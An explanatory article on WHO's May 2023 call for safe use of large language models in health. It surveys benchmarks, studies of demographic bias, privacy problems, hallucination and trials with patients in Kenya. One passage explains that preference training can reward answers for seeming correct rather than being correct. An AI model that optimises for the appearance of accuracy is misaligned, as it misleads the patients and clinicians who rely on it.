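# The WHO's May 2023 call for safe and ethical use of large language models in health

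## What the WHO said in May 2023, and why then

On 16 May 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO), the public health agency of the United Nations, published a statement of about 500 words on ChatGPT and similar programs (reprinted in Life Science World, 2023). WHO welcomed their possible uses in health, warned that people were being less cautious with them than they normally are with new technology, and asked for clear evidence of benefit before the programs entered routine care. It had issued ethical guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) for health in 2021, and it published more detailed guidance in January 2024.

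A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions in fluent prose. It estimates what is likely to come next, adds that to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) explain in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that the result can be a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data. Nothing in the procedure checks that sentence against the facts, and the version of ChatGPT they used could not search the internet.

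### Medical language models in spring 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). The bank UBS made the estimate using data from the analytics firm Similarweb. OpenAI had not built ChatGPT for medicine, but researchers and hospitals tried it there within weeks.

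In February 2023, Kung and colleagues reported an early test of ChatGPT on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the three-part exam that doctors must pass to practise unsupervised in the US. ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark, which varies from year to year but is about 60%, on all three parts. It scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the questions in their original multiple-choice form. Those scores exclude answers that the physicians marking them judged indeterminate. With those answers included, the scores fall to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%.

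A month later, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4, scored well above the borderline. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports its results on two sets of official practice questions, which it answered without being shown any worked examples. GPT-4 got 83.8% and 84.3% right, against 49.1% and 56.9% for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. About one question in seven referred to a picture or chart that the text-only GPT-4 could not see. It still answered 68% of those questions correctly in one set and 76% in the other, which Nori and colleagues attributed partly to test-taking strategy. All five authors worked for Microsoft or OpenAI, which had a stake in the model, and they too urged much caution about relying on it in practice. The obvious objection to such results, made in WHO's guidance *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*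 (2024), is that reproducing medical knowledge in a written test is different from treating patients safely.

In April 2023 Microsoft and Epic, a supplier of electronic health record software, announced that UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first organisations to adopt a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. CBS News reported in May that UC San Diego and UW Health had been piloting it since April, that about a dozen physicians were using it regularly, and that Stanford was about to start. Doctors in San Diego reviewed the drafts, and the replies carried a notice that AI had generated them, according to UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*.

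The study that did most to suggest such tools might work came out on 28 April, less than three weeks before the WHO's statement. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from a public Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They pasted each question into ChatGPT, then showed both answers, unlabelled and in random order, to three licensed health professionals. Across 585 evaluations, the professionals preferred the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good in quality, against 22.1% of the physicians', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6%.

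These numbers were widely repeated, but the comparison had limits. The physicians were volunteers writing on a forum, and their answers averaged 52 words to the chatbot's 211. Three of five evaluators, all authors of the paper, judged each answer by how good it seemed to them. Nobody asked the patients or followed up on what happened to them. The evaluators may also have recognised the chatbot's answers even with the labels removed. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a later comparison of advice on medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 cases, and the physicians did better. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, however, replicated the forum result with a large sample of online participants. It also found that readers gave higher marks for empathy to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who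 actually wrote them.

Ayers and colleagues concluded only that chatbots might draft answers for physicians to edit, and that randomised trials should test this. They also mentioned media reports that physicians were already bringing chatbots into their practices without evidence. The WHO made much the same complaint a few weeks later.

### The text of the statement

WHO (2023) opened with a call for caution, then named ChatGPT, Bard and Bert as examples of rapidly expanding platforms. ChatGPT and Google's Bard were chatbots that the public could question directly. Bert is an odd inclusion because it is a language model that programmers build into other software, and it has no chat window.

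WHO then said it was enthusiastic about the appropriate use of LLMs to support health professionals, patients, researchers and scientists. It named three uses: improving access to health information, supporting decisions, and adding diagnostic capacity in places that have too little of it. The last would matter a great deal to WHO, since many of its member countries are short of doctors. WHO asked for careful study of the risks in all three.

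WHO complained that LLMs were not consistently being treated with the caution normal for any new technology, by which it meant transparency, inclusion, public engagement, expert supervision and rigorous evaluation. It warned that if health systems rushed to adopt untested programs, health workers could make errors and patients could be harmed. People could then lose trust in AI, which would undermine or delay its potential benefits. That last risk should concern enthusiasts as much as sceptics. However, WHO presented this as a forecast and described no case in which it had happened.

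A list of five items followed, under the heading of concerns that call for rigorous oversight. In paraphrase:

1. Biased training data may lead a model to give misleading or inaccurate information, with risks to health, equity and inclusiveness.
2. An answer can look authoritative and plausible to the user and yet be entirely wrong or contain serious errors, above all on health.
3. Developers may train LLMs on data that people never agreed to share for that purpose, and an LLM may fail to protect the sensitive data that users type into it.
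4. People can use LLMs to make and spread convincing disinformation, which the public will struggle to tell from reliable health content.
5. Policy-makers should ensure that patients are safe while technology firms work to commercialise LLMs.

The fifth item is a recommendation to policy-makers and adds no further concern. Down To Earth's *AI can dangerously misinform patients* (2023), an Indian news report on the statement, listed four concerns and gave the recommendation separately. The third item combines two problems that arise at different times and need different remedies. Whoever assembles the training data is responsible for consent, before any patient has seen the program, and whoever runs the service afterwards is responsible for protecting what users type in.

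The fourth item covers more than LLMs in the strict sense. In it, WHO described disinformation as text, audio or video, whereas LLMs at the time took in and produced text. Programs that handle several kinds of data are called large multi-modal models (LMMs), the term WHO adopted for its 2024 guidance.

After listing its concerns, WHO proposed that they be addressed, and that clear evidence of benefit be measured, before LLMs came into widespread use in routine health care and medicine. This wording leaves room for trials and pilots, so the hospitals using LLMs to draft replies to patients were not acting against it. But WHO applied the condition to use by individuals as well as by care providers and administrators, and individuals already had ChatGPT on their phones. Because the chatbot was free, the public had no purchasing decision to delay until there was evidence, as a hospital does when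 it buys a system.

WHO also did not specify what would count as clear evidence of benefit. Its wording allows a reader to accept the forum study's 78.6% preference as such evidence, or to object that preference among evaluators does not measure health and ask for a trial with patients.

### The six principles

The statement closed with six ethical principles from the WHO's 2021 guidance, which make up most of what it recommends. That guidance took 18 months to prepare, drew on 20 outside experts in public health, medicine, law, human rights, technology and ethics, and was written mainly for health ministries. Many general codes for AI already existed. Goodman, Litewka and colleagues (2023), in *Global health and big data*, cite a 2020 count of 36 sets of principles, and describe the WHO's as the first with international scope to deal specifically with AI in health. The authors include WHO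 staff and advisers who had worked on the guidance.

WHO gave only the names of the principles in the statement. Their content comes from the fuller text, which the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, reissued as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022):

- Protect autonomy. People stay in control of health systems and medical decisions, patients understand what part AI plays in their care, and nobody uses their data without valid consent.
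- Promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest. Designers meet regulators' requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in a well-defined use, and someone keeps checking quality after launch.
- Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility. Developers publish enough about a system, before its design or deployment, for the public to debate it, and explain it in terms that each audience can follow.
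- Foster responsibility and accountability. Trained people use the system under suitable conditions, patients and clinicians help to evaluate it, and anyone whom its decisions harm can question them and obtain redress.
- Ensure inclusiveness and equity. The system serves people whatever their age, sex, income, ethnicity or other such characteristics, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and does not build in bias against any group.
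- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. Designers and users go on assessing the system in actual use, limit its environmental cost, and prepare health workers for the changes it brings.

WHO's experts did not specifically examine programs that generate text when they wrote the principles, because in 2021 they had no evidence that such programs would be widely available so soon, as WHO acknowledged in the 2024 guidance. Some of the principles are therefore hard to apply to these programs. The second, for example, requires proof of safety in a well-defined use, which suits a program that reads chest X-rays. American regulators had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine by the time of the 2024 guidance, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. A general chatbot has no such defined use, since its users decide what it is for with each question. WHO nonetheless held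 that the principles remained relevant to the new models. That seems right for the duties they set out, since a patient's claim to privacy or redress does not depend on the type of program. But the principles do not settle the harder problem of how to test a program that answers questions about anything. Goodman and colleagues concede that principles alone do not provide guidance.

### The standing of the statement, and the editorial of June 2023

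The statement is not binding. WHO's website now labels it a "Departmental update", but the copy in HIFA's *WHO calls for safe and ethical AI for health* (2023), which a health-information network circulated six days after publication, has the original label, "Departmental news", and is 507 words long. Two years earlier, WHO (2021) had launched its full guidance with a formal news release and a named press contact. The 2023 statement sets no test that an LLM must pass and no threshold for acceptable error, and it assigns no one to decide when the evidence is sufficient. It also cites no studies, so a reader in May 2023 could not tell which concerns were based on measurements and which were predictions.

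On 1 June, the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, the agency's journal, published *Artificial intelligence for global health* (Pujari, Reis et al., 2023), an editorial by seven WHO staff that supplied some of the references missing from the statement. Its two lead authors had also led the work on the 2021 guidance. Several of its sentences, including those on plausible but unreliable answers, missing consent and unprotected health data, nearly match the statement's but cite sources.

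Ten of the editorial's eleven references predate the release of ChatGPT. For biased output it relies on a 2019 paper by Sheng and colleagues about language generation, and for privacy on a 2020 paper by Pan and colleagues. These papers support the view that earlier language models had these problems and that there was good reason to expect them in later ones. They could not show how often ChatGPT or GPT-4 misled patients, or whether any patient had been harmed as a result.

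Pujari and colleagues also added a concern missing from the statement's list. Citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, they wrote that building large models emits carbon dioxide and costs a great deal of money, and that analyses of the models' cost often overlook both. This brings the list of concerns closer to the sixth principle, which already covered the environment. They were also blunter about commercial pressure than the statement's fifth item, reporting that some had asked whether it led companies to release LLMs without adequate checks on safety and performance.

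In other respects the paper's tone is cooler than that of the May statement. It warned against sensational news coverage and asked for a dispassionate, empirical look at both capabilities and risks. It mentioned the public's difficulty in judging AI-generated content, but did not repeat the warning about deliberate disinformation or the demand for clear evidence of benefit before widespread use. Instead of repeating that demand, it urged policy-makers to put standards and evaluation frameworks into effect, and observed that AI was now advancing faster than most regulators could review it. It added that WHO had convened an expert group to write additional guidance, which became the 2024 guidance.

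## Biased training data and data used without consent

Two of WHO's concerns, bias and lack of consent, arise from the data developers use to train a model. Protecting the information users later enter is a related problem.

### How bias in the data reaches an answer

An LLM learns from what people have written, so its answers depend on whom they wrote about and how. In its 2024 guidance, WHO lists girls and women, ethnic minorities, elderly people, rural communities and disadvantaged groups among those that many data sets leave out. Most health data come from high-income settings, and genetic data come disproportionately from people of European descent. When a model learns from few examples of a group, its answers about that group are based mostly on data about other people. The obvious remedy is to collect data on the people left out.

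More data of the same kind will not help if the records themselves contain prejudice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on pain treatment, a well-documented case. Doctors in the US give racial and ethnic minority patients less pain relief than non-Hispanic white patients. In one study, half of the white trainee doctors wrongly believed that Black and white bodies differ in certain biological ways, and those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower. In an emergency department where men and women reported similar pain, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. Decisions like these appear in medical records as ordinary care, so a model could learn to repeat them even if nobody had written anything openly prejudiced.

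Advice that is sound in one place can also be wrong elsewhere, a problem WHO calls contextual bias. Its example is a health ministry in a low-income country that asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease. Researchers in high-income countries produced most of the medical literature in the training data, so the model will most likely describe the care patients receive there. If the disease were type 2 diabetes, the summary might assume regular laboratory tests, newer patented drugs, and specialists for difficult cases. It could be accurate and still be useless in a country whose clinics have no laboratory and whose budget covers only older drugs.

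An expert who checked that summary for factual errors would find none. The ministry could describe its clinics and budget in the request, which ought to help, but the model would still have learned little about how well treatment works under such conditions. Mistakes would also matter more than in a single consultation, because a ministry's plan shapes care for a whole country. WHO presented the example as a possibility and named no ministry that had received such a plan.

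### The Omar study

On 7 April 2025, nearly two years after WHO's statement, *Nature Medicine* published one of the largest studies of bias in medical answers, by Mahmud Omar and 11 co-authors. The study came from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York.

Omar's team gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds, leaving the clinical details unchanged, according to Mount Sinai's own account, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Nine LLMs then made more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgently to see the patient, which tests to order, what treatment to give, and whether to carry out a mental health evaluation. The team compared these with a baseline derived from physicians and with each model's own answers when the case gave no social or demographic details.

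The study's abstract, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), gives these main results:

- The models more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (gay, transgender and other sexual and gender minorities) to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation.
- For some LGBTQIA+ subgroups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated.
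- They recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients described as having a high income. Patients with low or middle incomes often got basic tests or none.

These differences persisted after the team corrected for the large number of comparisons. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gives the same ratio for the second result but changes the comparison to "than other groups".

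Omar's team wrote that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences of this size, although a patient's background is sometimes relevant. Homeless people, for example, have worse health on average. The income result fits the familiar pattern in which poorer patients get less care. More surprisingly, the models recommended more urgent care for Black and homeless patients, whereas the research on pain found undertreatment. Extra care can harm patients, since invasive procedures carry risks and a needless psychiatric referral can distract from the illness that brought the patient in. The study used written cases, so it cannot show how many of the models' recommendations doctors would have followed.

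### Tests on newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, using 500 emergency cases with the same number of patient labels as before and an unlabelled control. They found no improvement over the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed to do worse on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

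Tests published in 2026 look better for the models, at least on race and sex. In January, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It recommended less urgent care than physicians judged necessary for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real gap, which could have been anywhere from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who include Omar, suggested that OpenAI might have added safeguards against bias, but they did not test this.

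The November 2026 study by Young and Matthews is much larger. They used 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six of their own, and varied the patient's race and sex. Seventeen models, some in several configurations, gave 58,080 responses. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient remained significant after correction across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The few differences that remained significant within a single model all favoured Black patients. The opioid results were less precise, and differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug remained possible.

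Young and Matthews also asked the models the same questions again, a check that few earlier studies had reported. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer about as often as repeating the question did. The choice of model made far more difference. The white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model and 93% from another. For a hospital choosing between those two, the difference in dosing is a more pressing concern than racial bias. However, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the study were mostly small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none were those companies' strongest.

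*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, included a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, along with versions of Claude and Gemini. Adding a description of the patient changed some recommendations, but diagnoses, treatments and referrals changed at nearly the same rate regardless of race or sex. The similar rates are only partly reassuring, because the changes could still favour one group and harm another.

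These results mostly concern race and sex, so they do not overturn the 2025 study, which found some of its most striking effects for sexual orientation, homelessness and income. A model could treat Black and white patients alike and still treat homeless patients worse. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

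Bias can also occur without an explicit label. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models become less accurate when patients tell their stories in their own way, even though the text doesn't mention race or income. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a model's explanation can contain stereotypes, such as an assumption that a patient will not take medicines as prescribed, even when its final answer stays the same. An audit that only counts changed answers would miss this, but a doctor who read the explanation might notice it.

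### Whether developers can train or instruct the bias away

A natural objection is that models, unlike doctors, will follow an instruction to stop stereotyping. WHO's 2024 guidance cites research in which telling a model not to rely on stereotypes had a dramatic positive effect. Developers also train models to respond carefully when a question mentions race or sex.

Such training might only teach a model to avoid showing bias when the word "Black" appears, and leave the underlying bias in place. Young and Matthews tested for this by replacing racial labels with names such as Jamal Washington and Emily Walsh in half of their comparison, and found no hidden disparity. This is good evidence against the objection in the case of pain, but they compared finished models with one another, so they could not tell whether the training caused this result.

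Other evidence is less favourable. GPT-5 did no better than its predecessor on Omar's cases, and *Same Illness, Different Voice* cites earlier research which found that larger or medically tuned models were not reliably less biased. In 2025 Mount Sinai still listed the effect of different prompts on bias as a question for future research. The corrective prompt that Omar and colleagues tried in their GPT-5 study worked well, but they used it against invented medical details, not bias.

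Newer models seem to show less bias by race and sex in simple, structured tasks. It is much less clear whether they have improved for other groups, or whether instructions caused the improvement. Instructions also cannot supply data that nobody collected, so they would do little for the health ministry. Telling a model to ignore identity entirely would be bad medical practice, because ancestry, age and sex sometimes matter to a diagnosis.

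### Consent to training, and the path of a typed symptom

Developers often gather training data by copying text from the web, usually without the knowledge of the people it describes. Data protection authorities in the European Union and Canada have investigated LLMs, and WHO's 2024 guidance lists alleged violations that include taking personal data without consent and failing to let people correct or erase their data. Erasure is particularly hard because training spreads a text's influence across the model's parameters and leaves no separate record to delete. Outsiders also struggle to check what data a developer used. OpenAI, for instance, declined to describe how it assembled GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety.

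Companies can also collect what users type into a finished chatbot. Suppose a woman tells a free chatbot that she has found a lump in her breast, and adds her age and the medicines she takes. The company will typically store her message on its servers with her account so that she can return to the conversation. Depending on its terms and her settings, it may also use the message to improve its models. WHO warned that companies might do this without a legal basis. If she later deletes the conversation, the company can remove it from its servers, but a model already trained on it does not change.

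Her message could also reach strangers. WHO mentions one chatbot that mistakenly showed users other people's chat histories, though not the substance of the conversations, and warns that a user may be able to get a model to disclose what someone else entered. Attackers might steal the stored messages, or the company could include them in a sale of its business.

A patient who asks a chatbot about a lump has not, by doing so, agreed to let her message be used to train a model. WHO holds that each further use of data needs its own legal basis, because nobody can assume that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. Similarly, a patient who allows researchers to train a model on her hospital records has not given a chatbot company permission to keep the questions she asks later.

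In the US, legal protection depends heavily on who receives the message. The main health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, covers health insurers, most health-care providers, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If the woman writes to her doctor and the hospital uses an LLM to draft the reply, the hospital and its supplier must both protect what she wrote. If she types the same words into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not apply, because Congress wrote the law for the institutions that provide and pay for care, not for everyone who receives health information.

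Consumer protection law and some state privacy laws still apply to the chatbot, but much depends on what the company promises in its terms. The gap is narrower in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection whether a hospital or a technology company holds them. However, WHO thought LLMs might never comply with that law.

### The sale of Character.AI

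The bankruptcy of Character.AI in 2026 led to a dispute over such promises. Character.AI is a companion service where people talk to invented characters. It is not a health product, but Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that many young users treated its chatbots as therapists and confidants.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and planned to sell its assets. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), 39 states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

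In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. They also said the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, had won the auction for the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Users' information will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep access to their chats. That is a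 real difference from selling the chats to an advertiser, but a different company will still hold what adults confided to the first one, unless the court refuses to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

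## Wrong answers that sound authoritative, and deliberate disinformation

The statement also raises concerns about authoritative-sounding errors and disinformation. Both can put the same false text in front of a patient, but disinformation is deliberate, and the two need different remedies.

### Why true and false answers read alike

An LLM trained on thousands of sentences about drug doses learns their usual pattern of drug name, number, unit and frequency. The right number appears many times in the training data for a common drug but may hardly appear for a rare one. Some number is still the most likely next word for the rare drug, and the model may well supply it even if it is wrong. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces as fluently as a true one. Biased training data lead to other errors, which read just as smoothly.

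Developers then train the model further using human judgements. Raters compare several answers to the same question, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Raters cannot look up every claim, and complete, tidy, confident answers make a good impression. To the extent that this sways them, the training rewards answers for seeming correct as well as for being correct. Developers can also train a model to express uncertainty, or let it search the web before it answers. Both help, but the model generates expressions of uncertainty in the same way as the rest of its text, so a confident answer may still be a guess.

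Patients have few ways to tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong. A person who is bluffing may hesitate or turn vague, but a chatbot's prose usually reads the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Checking the answer takes medical knowledge, which a patient who needs to ask may not have.

Researchers at Mount Sinai tested chatbots by putting made-up medical terms into fictional patient cases. The chatbots often treated the terms as real and wrote detailed answers about conditions that do not exist, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors, but a patient who has misremembered the name of a disease does not know that a warning is needed.

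Error rates depend heavily on the questions. In a study published in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked five popular chatbots in February 2025 about subjects already prone to misinformation. They judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Those chatbots are now old and the subjects were difficult, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would answer an ordinary question.

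Even a low error rate matters when many people ask questions. If a chatbot is wrong in 2% of its answers, it gives 20,000 wrong answers in every million, and none of them is marked as wrong. Someone who asks ten questions has about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors are independent. The harm depends on which answers are wrong and on what people would have read or done without the chatbot.

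### Automation bias

A 2% error rate also means that 49 answers in 50 are right, and a doctor who has checked 49 correct answers may not check the next one carefully. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook errors one would otherwise have caught. It weakens the usual safeguard against hallucination, having a professional review what the model writes.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that safeguard works at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The researchers asked 21 community health workers to write a care plan for each patient, read an LLM's comments on it, and revise the plan if they wished. They had trained the workers to treat the comments as possibly flawed and to adopt only those they agreed with.

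The health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to a physician's. This creates the same problem as automation bias for a hospital that relies on human review, because a reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad will not filter out the bad. It is not quite automation bias, since nobody measured whether the workers would have caught the same errors unaided.

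### What happened when the public used chatbots

Members of the public have less medical training than those health workers, and usually nobody reviews what a chatbot tells them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised study of such users, with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024.

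Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache while out with friends. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions that informed the choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

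The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the right course of action, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
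| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. With each model, fewer than 34.5% of participants' responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group did about as well on the course of action and better on the conditions. Bean and colleagues report that its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, which means that no more than about 48% of its responses named one. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

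Part of the loss came from what users typed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only some of the information the model needed. A doctor would have asked for the rest, but users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which narrowed what the model discussed.

Participants also lost information from the models' replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

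The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in the UK both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed errors and steered the conversation back.

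Neither of two common tests of medical models would have predicted these results. In several cases, models scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where people using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

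The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic. All three models are also now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether gains on medical tests would carry over to real users. Their findings are therefore weak evidence about how well people do with the chatbots of late 2026, but better evidence that a model's exam score doesn't show how well people will do with it.

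### The Microsoft study

In October 2026, Microsoft published much more favourable results in *Science*, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps. An "orchestrator" program coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, which decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results, revises its hypotheses, and orders more tests if necessary. Most medical AI instead takes in all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

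EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. A version of MAI-DxO tuned to order cheaper tests still scored 81%. The article also gives scores for more typical emergency department cases, 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, but a hospital would often send cases as unusual as the journal's to specialists, whom the study did not include.

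These results are compatible with Bean's. In both studies the AI was good at diagnosis when it had the facts, and even the old models in Bean's study named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given the whole scenario. MAI-DxO could request any fact from the simulated case, and its own conclusion was scored. In Bean's study, an untrained person decided which symptoms to mention and then which suggestions to believe. Most of the accuracy was lost in those two steps, which were not part of the Microsoft study.

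A system that asks good questions could fix the first step. It would help less with the second, since a patient can still misunderstand or disregard a correct diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study would test whether MAI-DxO can get the facts from a real person. EconoTimes notes that the simulated cases did not establish whether the system improves treatment or patients' health.

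### Trials with real patients

The best evidence on that comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one, provide most of the care there. In early 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick for no problems, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

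Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to the two groups in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

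The benefit to patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes.

A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may raise a reviewer's score even if the patient gets the same treatment, so a second trial at Penda made patients' health its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had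 failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the AI group had a different mix of clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit or rule one out. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which, if real, would be worthwhile for a tool that costs about four US cents per patient.

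The notes improved again, and reviewers more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But there was no clear difference in how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they managed high blood pressure. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths in the trial to the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts, of which they rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and rejected it in 23.2%, and the experts thought the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow it were justified in just 28.4%. At Penda, neglect of good advice was a bigger problem than automation bias. In the first month of the earlier study, too, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved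 nearly as often as those without it would have. The effect on errors grew only after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. Training that taught clinicians only to distrust the tool could lead them to ignore even more good advice.

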